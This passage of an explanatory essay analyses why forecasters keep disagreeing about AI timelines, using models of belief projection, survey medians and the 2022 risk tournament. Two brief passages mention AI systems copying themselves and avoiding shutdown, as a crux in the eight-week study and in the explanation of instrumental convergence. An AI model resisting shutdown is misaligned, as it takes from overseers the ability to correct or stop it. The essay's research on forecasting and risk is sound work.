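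One of their examples is a university president who has heard that a journal publishes only exceptional work. A candidate with five papers in it impresses her more than one with three, but if a candidate had 2,000, she would start to doubt what she had heard. Similarly, a high score on one difficult exam may persuade people that an AI system is capable, while perfect scores on every exam might make some of them suspect that it had seen the questions during training.

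Suppose that Ruth and Henrik each start with a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most paid work by an early date rather than a late one. Thousands of tests are then published, and AI does well on 55% of them. Ruth thinks this rate is three times as likely if the date is early as if it is late, and Henrik thinks the reverse. Her estimate rises to 75%, his falls to 25%, and further results at the same rate don't change either one. They agree on how AI will do in next year's tests but still disagree about when it will be able to do most paid work.

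Acemoglu and colleagues' result depends on how much probability people give to very surprising evidence. Slight doubts do little harm if those probabilities shrink very quickly, as in a bell-shaped curve, but can leave a substantial, lasting disagreement if the probabilities shrink slowly. Beliefs may also come close together for a long time and then separate again. The paper proves that this can happen to careful reasoners, but not that it has happened to AI forecasters.

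### What happens when forecasters see the average

In these models, people can disagree indefinitely without projection. To see what projection would add, suppose Ines's peers publish their average forecast, 2042. Her own forecast is 2048.5, the average of her prior, 2060, and the date her evidence points to, 2037. She thinks the field's priors average 2045, and she had expected her peers' evidence to point to 2038.5 on average.

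If her own-prior weight, ω′, is 0, she expected a published average of 2041.75, so 2042 barely surprises her. Half of that average comes from her peers' priors, which average 2045, so she infers that their evidence points to 2039. If ω′ is 1, she thinks her peers' priors average 2060, the same as her own prior, and she expected a published average of 2049.25. To explain 2042, she has to infer that their evidence points to 2024.

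The combined evidence of a forecaster's peers should be better than hers alone. Suppose she replaces her evidence with theirs but still gives her prior half the weight.

| Own-prior weight ω′ | Average she expected | Where she infers that peers' evidence points | Her new forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2041.75 | 2039 | 2049.5 |
| 0.5 | 2045.5 | 2031.5 | 2045.75 |
| 1 | 2049.25 | 2024 | 2042 |

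In the bottom row, she moves six and a half years and ends up exactly at the published average. If everyone shares her prior, only evidence can explain why the average differs from her forecast, so she has no reason to keep her own date. In general,

new forecast = published average + ω(1 − ω′)(own prior − impression of the field)

Like the formula for the slope, this one follows from the simplified model and does not come from Coibion and colleagues. The last term is why forecasters still disagree once the average is public, and it shrinks as ω′ rises.

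Tomas also forecast 2048.5. He has a prior of 2050 and the same impression of the field as Ines. If neither projects, the published average moves him to 2044.5 and her to 2049.5, revealing a disagreement that their identical forecasts had hidden. If both have an ω′ of 1, they both move to 2042.

Strong projection therefore predicts that forecasters will converge once they see each other's forecasts. There are two ways to avoid this conclusion.

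Ines may stop projecting. She has inferred that her peers' evidence points to 2024, but that year has passed without AI reaching the milestone. A more plausible explanation is that her peers' priors are earlier than hers. If she now puts their average prior at 2045, her new forecast is 2049.5. She still disagrees with the field, but now because she knows her prior is different rather than because she thinks everyone shares it.

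Disagreement may also last because forecasters dismiss their peers' views. Aumann noted that people who respect each other's intelligence may still suspect each other of systematic errors. In an experiment described in *Diverging Opinions* (2012), subjects discounted information when it reached them through other people's actions, but not when they saw it directly. The paper suggests that people may be too sceptical of how others make decisions. Sethi and Yildiz point out that their model also predicts that people will give less weight to what others do, though in their model doing so is rational.

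Projection could most plausibly sustain a public disagreement by leading forecasters to dismiss their peers' forecasts. If Ines is convinced that any sensible person would start from 2060, she will see an average forecast of 2042 as poor reasoning. She can then keep both her date and her mistaken idea of what sensible people assume. But her distrust explains most of the lasting disagreement in this case, because someone who knows that her peers' priors are earlier can also consider those priors foolish and ignore the average.

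A survey could test whether projection sustains disagreement by showing respondents their peers' median forecast. The organisers could then ask those who differ from the median why they think they do, offering different evidence, different long-run assumptions and poor reasoning by their peers as answers. If projection sustains disagreement, the respondents who had relied most on their own priors to estimate their peers' views should choose poor reasoning most often. If those respondents instead move their own forecasts furthest towards the median, projection is reducing disagreement.

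### Before anyone publishes a forecast

Projection can do more to preserve disagreement before forecasters share their forecasts. With an ω′ of 0, Ines would know that her peers' forecasts were almost seven years earlier than hers, and she might want to find out why. With an ω′ of 1, she thinks their average forecast is within nine months of her own. She sees no disagreement to ask about, so she has no reason to run a survey, even though she would learn more from one than a forecaster who doesn't project.

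Projection could matter inside a company or government department where nobody has compared forecasts. It matters less for the field as a whole, because several large surveys have published average dates. The surveys give less information about long-run priors, so forecasters can still misjudge what their peers assume. But in the model, someone who knows the average date and wrongly thinks her peers share her prior moves too far towards the average rather than not far enough.

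### Investment that depends on other people's expectations

Projection could also affect when advanced AI arrives, if that depends on investment and investment depends on what investors expect from each other. Golub and Morris study cases where people mainly want to match each other's actions. They show that if nearly everyone thinks the people they deal with are slightly more optimistic than themselves, the optimism can spread until asset prices become extreme. In another case, the group settles on the prior of the member with the least precise private information, even though everyone has good evidence about the best choice.

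If AI investors behave like this, their beliefs about each other could bring a milestone forward or delay it, but that would change the date for everyone. Projection would keep forecasters disagreeing only if it led them to expect different amounts of investment from others. Ruth would expect investors to share her early prior and spend heavily, while Henrik would expect them to share his late prior and spend less.

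The model of company managers, in which α measures how far the outcome depends on people's expectations of each other, gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose two forecasters' priors are 20 years apart and each gives their prior half the weight. Without projection, their priors keep their forecasts 10 years apart. With full projection, the gap grows to 10.5 years if α is 0.1, and to 15.4 years if α is 0.7, the value for New Zealand companies' prices. α is probably low for technical milestones, so 10.5 years is the better guide. Large companies also announce many of their spending plans, so forecasters don't have to rely on their own priors to guess them.

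### How far apart forecasts are in 2026

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about AI timelines. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

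| Who | Milestone | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Panel's superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Panel's experts | AI succeeds at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours | 2030 |
| Panel's superforecasters | Same software milestone | 2028 |
| Members of the public | Same software milestone | 2037 |
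| One AI Futures Project forecaster | An AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers | Mid-2028 |

An AI could replace software engineers long before it outperforms lawyers, accountants and managers, so the 22-year gap between the panel's experts and the AI Futures forecaster doesn't measure how much they disagree. The panel's AGI date is also conditional. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. Someone who gave both median answers would put the overall chance of AGI at 50% by the late 2050s.

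Answers to the AGI question also depend on second-order beliefs, because panelists had to predict when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will take five years to admit it should answer 2045.

The median expert also gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, again assuming it arrives before 2100. This range describes the typical expert's own uncertainty. It would be the same even if all the experts had given identical answers, so it doesn't mean that half of them gave dates between 2039 and 2065.

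Panelists' opinions did change during the panel's first nine months, at least on a related question about how important AI will be by 2040. They answered on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the two groups. The public's answers hardly changed. The institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their original forecast, but one level is the difference between credit cards and electricity. The superforecasters may have learned from the experts, or both groups may have reacted to the same new AI models.

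### Does disagreement grow with the horizon?

Patton and Timmermann found that forecasters of growth and inflation disagreed most about distant outcomes, which suggested that their priors differed. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament allows a rough version of the same test for AI. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast risks to humanity, and the organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute later published the tournament's results on AI timelines. For one question, participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI exists.

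| By | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Gap in percentage points | Experts' odds divided by superforecasters' odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1% | 3% | 2 | 3.1 |
| 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 25 | 3.2 |
| 2100 | 74.8% | 85% | 10 | 1.9 |

In percentage points, the gap between the two groups widens and then narrows. But the groups can't differ by many percentage points when both think an event is very unlikely or very likely. Odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) partly correct for this. Measured in odds, the groups disagreed about as much over 2030 as over 2050, and less over 2100, which differs from the pattern in the inflation data.

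The test is weak, because only 12 to 15 experts answered this question and group medians don't show the differences within each group. The comparison with inflation is also imperfect. Most forecasters expect AGI eventually, so the probabilities they give all rise towards 100% as the date gets later, while forecasts of inflation two years ahead have no such limit. Even if disagreement had risen steadily with the horizon, that would have pointed to different priors rather than projection.

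The tournament also asked when an AI system would be able to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn a difficult Atari game. The superforecasters' median was 2060, with a 90% interval from 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with an interval from 2029 to 2097. These intervals, too, measure individual forecasters' uncertainty rather than disagreement among them.

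### Eight weeks of argument

After the tournament, the institute brought together people who disagreed strongly and asked them to work out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The 11 "concerned" participants were experts recommended by the project's funder and people in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, both groups read background material, argued online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

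Sceptical and concerned participants forecast the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of that small movement was not caused by the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

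The participants also looked for cruxes, the questions whose answers by 2030 would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would become less worried if it didn't. By the participants' own estimates, learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

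A low figure like this is partly inevitable, because people who expected one answer to bring them much closer together would probably disagree less already. But the result suggests that different expectations about the next few years explain little of the gap. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, the two sides could see the same results in 2030 and still draw different conclusions.

Projection is a poor explanation for what happened here. The organisers had recruited the participants because they disagreed, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so they are unlikely to have thought the others shared their assumptions. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Each side understood the other's starting point but did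 not adopt it.

The study was about risk, and its findings on timelines are mixed. The sceptics gave a median chance of 90%, and the concerned group 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The groups' risk estimates were much closer over a thousand years, with the concerned group giving a 40% chance, and the sceptics a 30% chance, to a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI. Much of their disagreement about risk was therefore about timing.

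The study included 22 people chosen for their extreme views, so we can't use it to estimate how often projection occurs among ordinary forecasters. It does show that a large disagreement can persist when projection is unlikely to be the cause.

### Other explanations

Definitions can produce large differences between published dates. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of AGI by 2070, this time defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or something that transforms the world as much. The superforecasters' median was 13%, lower than the 21% they had given for a Bostrom announcement by 2050. The experts gave 25%, compared with 45.5% for the announcement. More people answered the later survey, so part of the change may come from who took part. But the experts gave higher chances than the superforecasters under both definitions, so the definition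 doesn't explain why the two groups differed on the same question.

The choice of experts might explain lasting disagreement about AI timelines. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' date for advanced AI was 14 years earlier than the superforecasters'. On the 2026 panel, the experts' date for AGI was three years later than the superforecasters'. The questions were different, and AI changed a good deal between them, so we can't say how much of the reversal comes from selection. But the tournament was about existential risk and probably attracted experts who were already worried about AI. A gap between "experts" and "superforecasters" may therefore reflect who was invited more than how expertise affects forecasts.

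Some people may also disagree because they have not come across each other's arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Those least worried about catastrophic risks were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (It is the idea that advanced AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being shut down. The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which conflicts with its own table.)

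This correlation can't show that ignorance of the arguments causes the disagreement, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme. The eight-week study is better evidence about the cause, because its participants became familiar with each other's arguments and still disagreed.

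Field's respondents also differed on whether existing machine learning methods can produce AGI, a long-run assumption that directly affects timelines. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. Ruth and Henrik differ in essentially the same way.

Priors are harder to separate from different readings of the evidence. One team in the 2022 tournament explained that its members with early dates were extrapolating from the impressive models of the previous year or two, while those with later dates were looking at 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed. They all knew about the recent models and the failed predictions, but disagreed about which was the better guide. We could call this a difference in priors or in how people interpret evidence, and we could not tell from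 the dates alone which description is right.

Forecasters' beliefs about their peers may still matter for reasons that have little to do with projection. In the eight-week study, one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that if someone they trust changed their mind, people would see it as a sign of important new evidence. They could not rule out that people simply defer to their friends and colleagues. In either case, a forecaster who mainly trusts like-minded people may wait for one of them to change their mind first, and if the others are also waiting, the group's views may not change.
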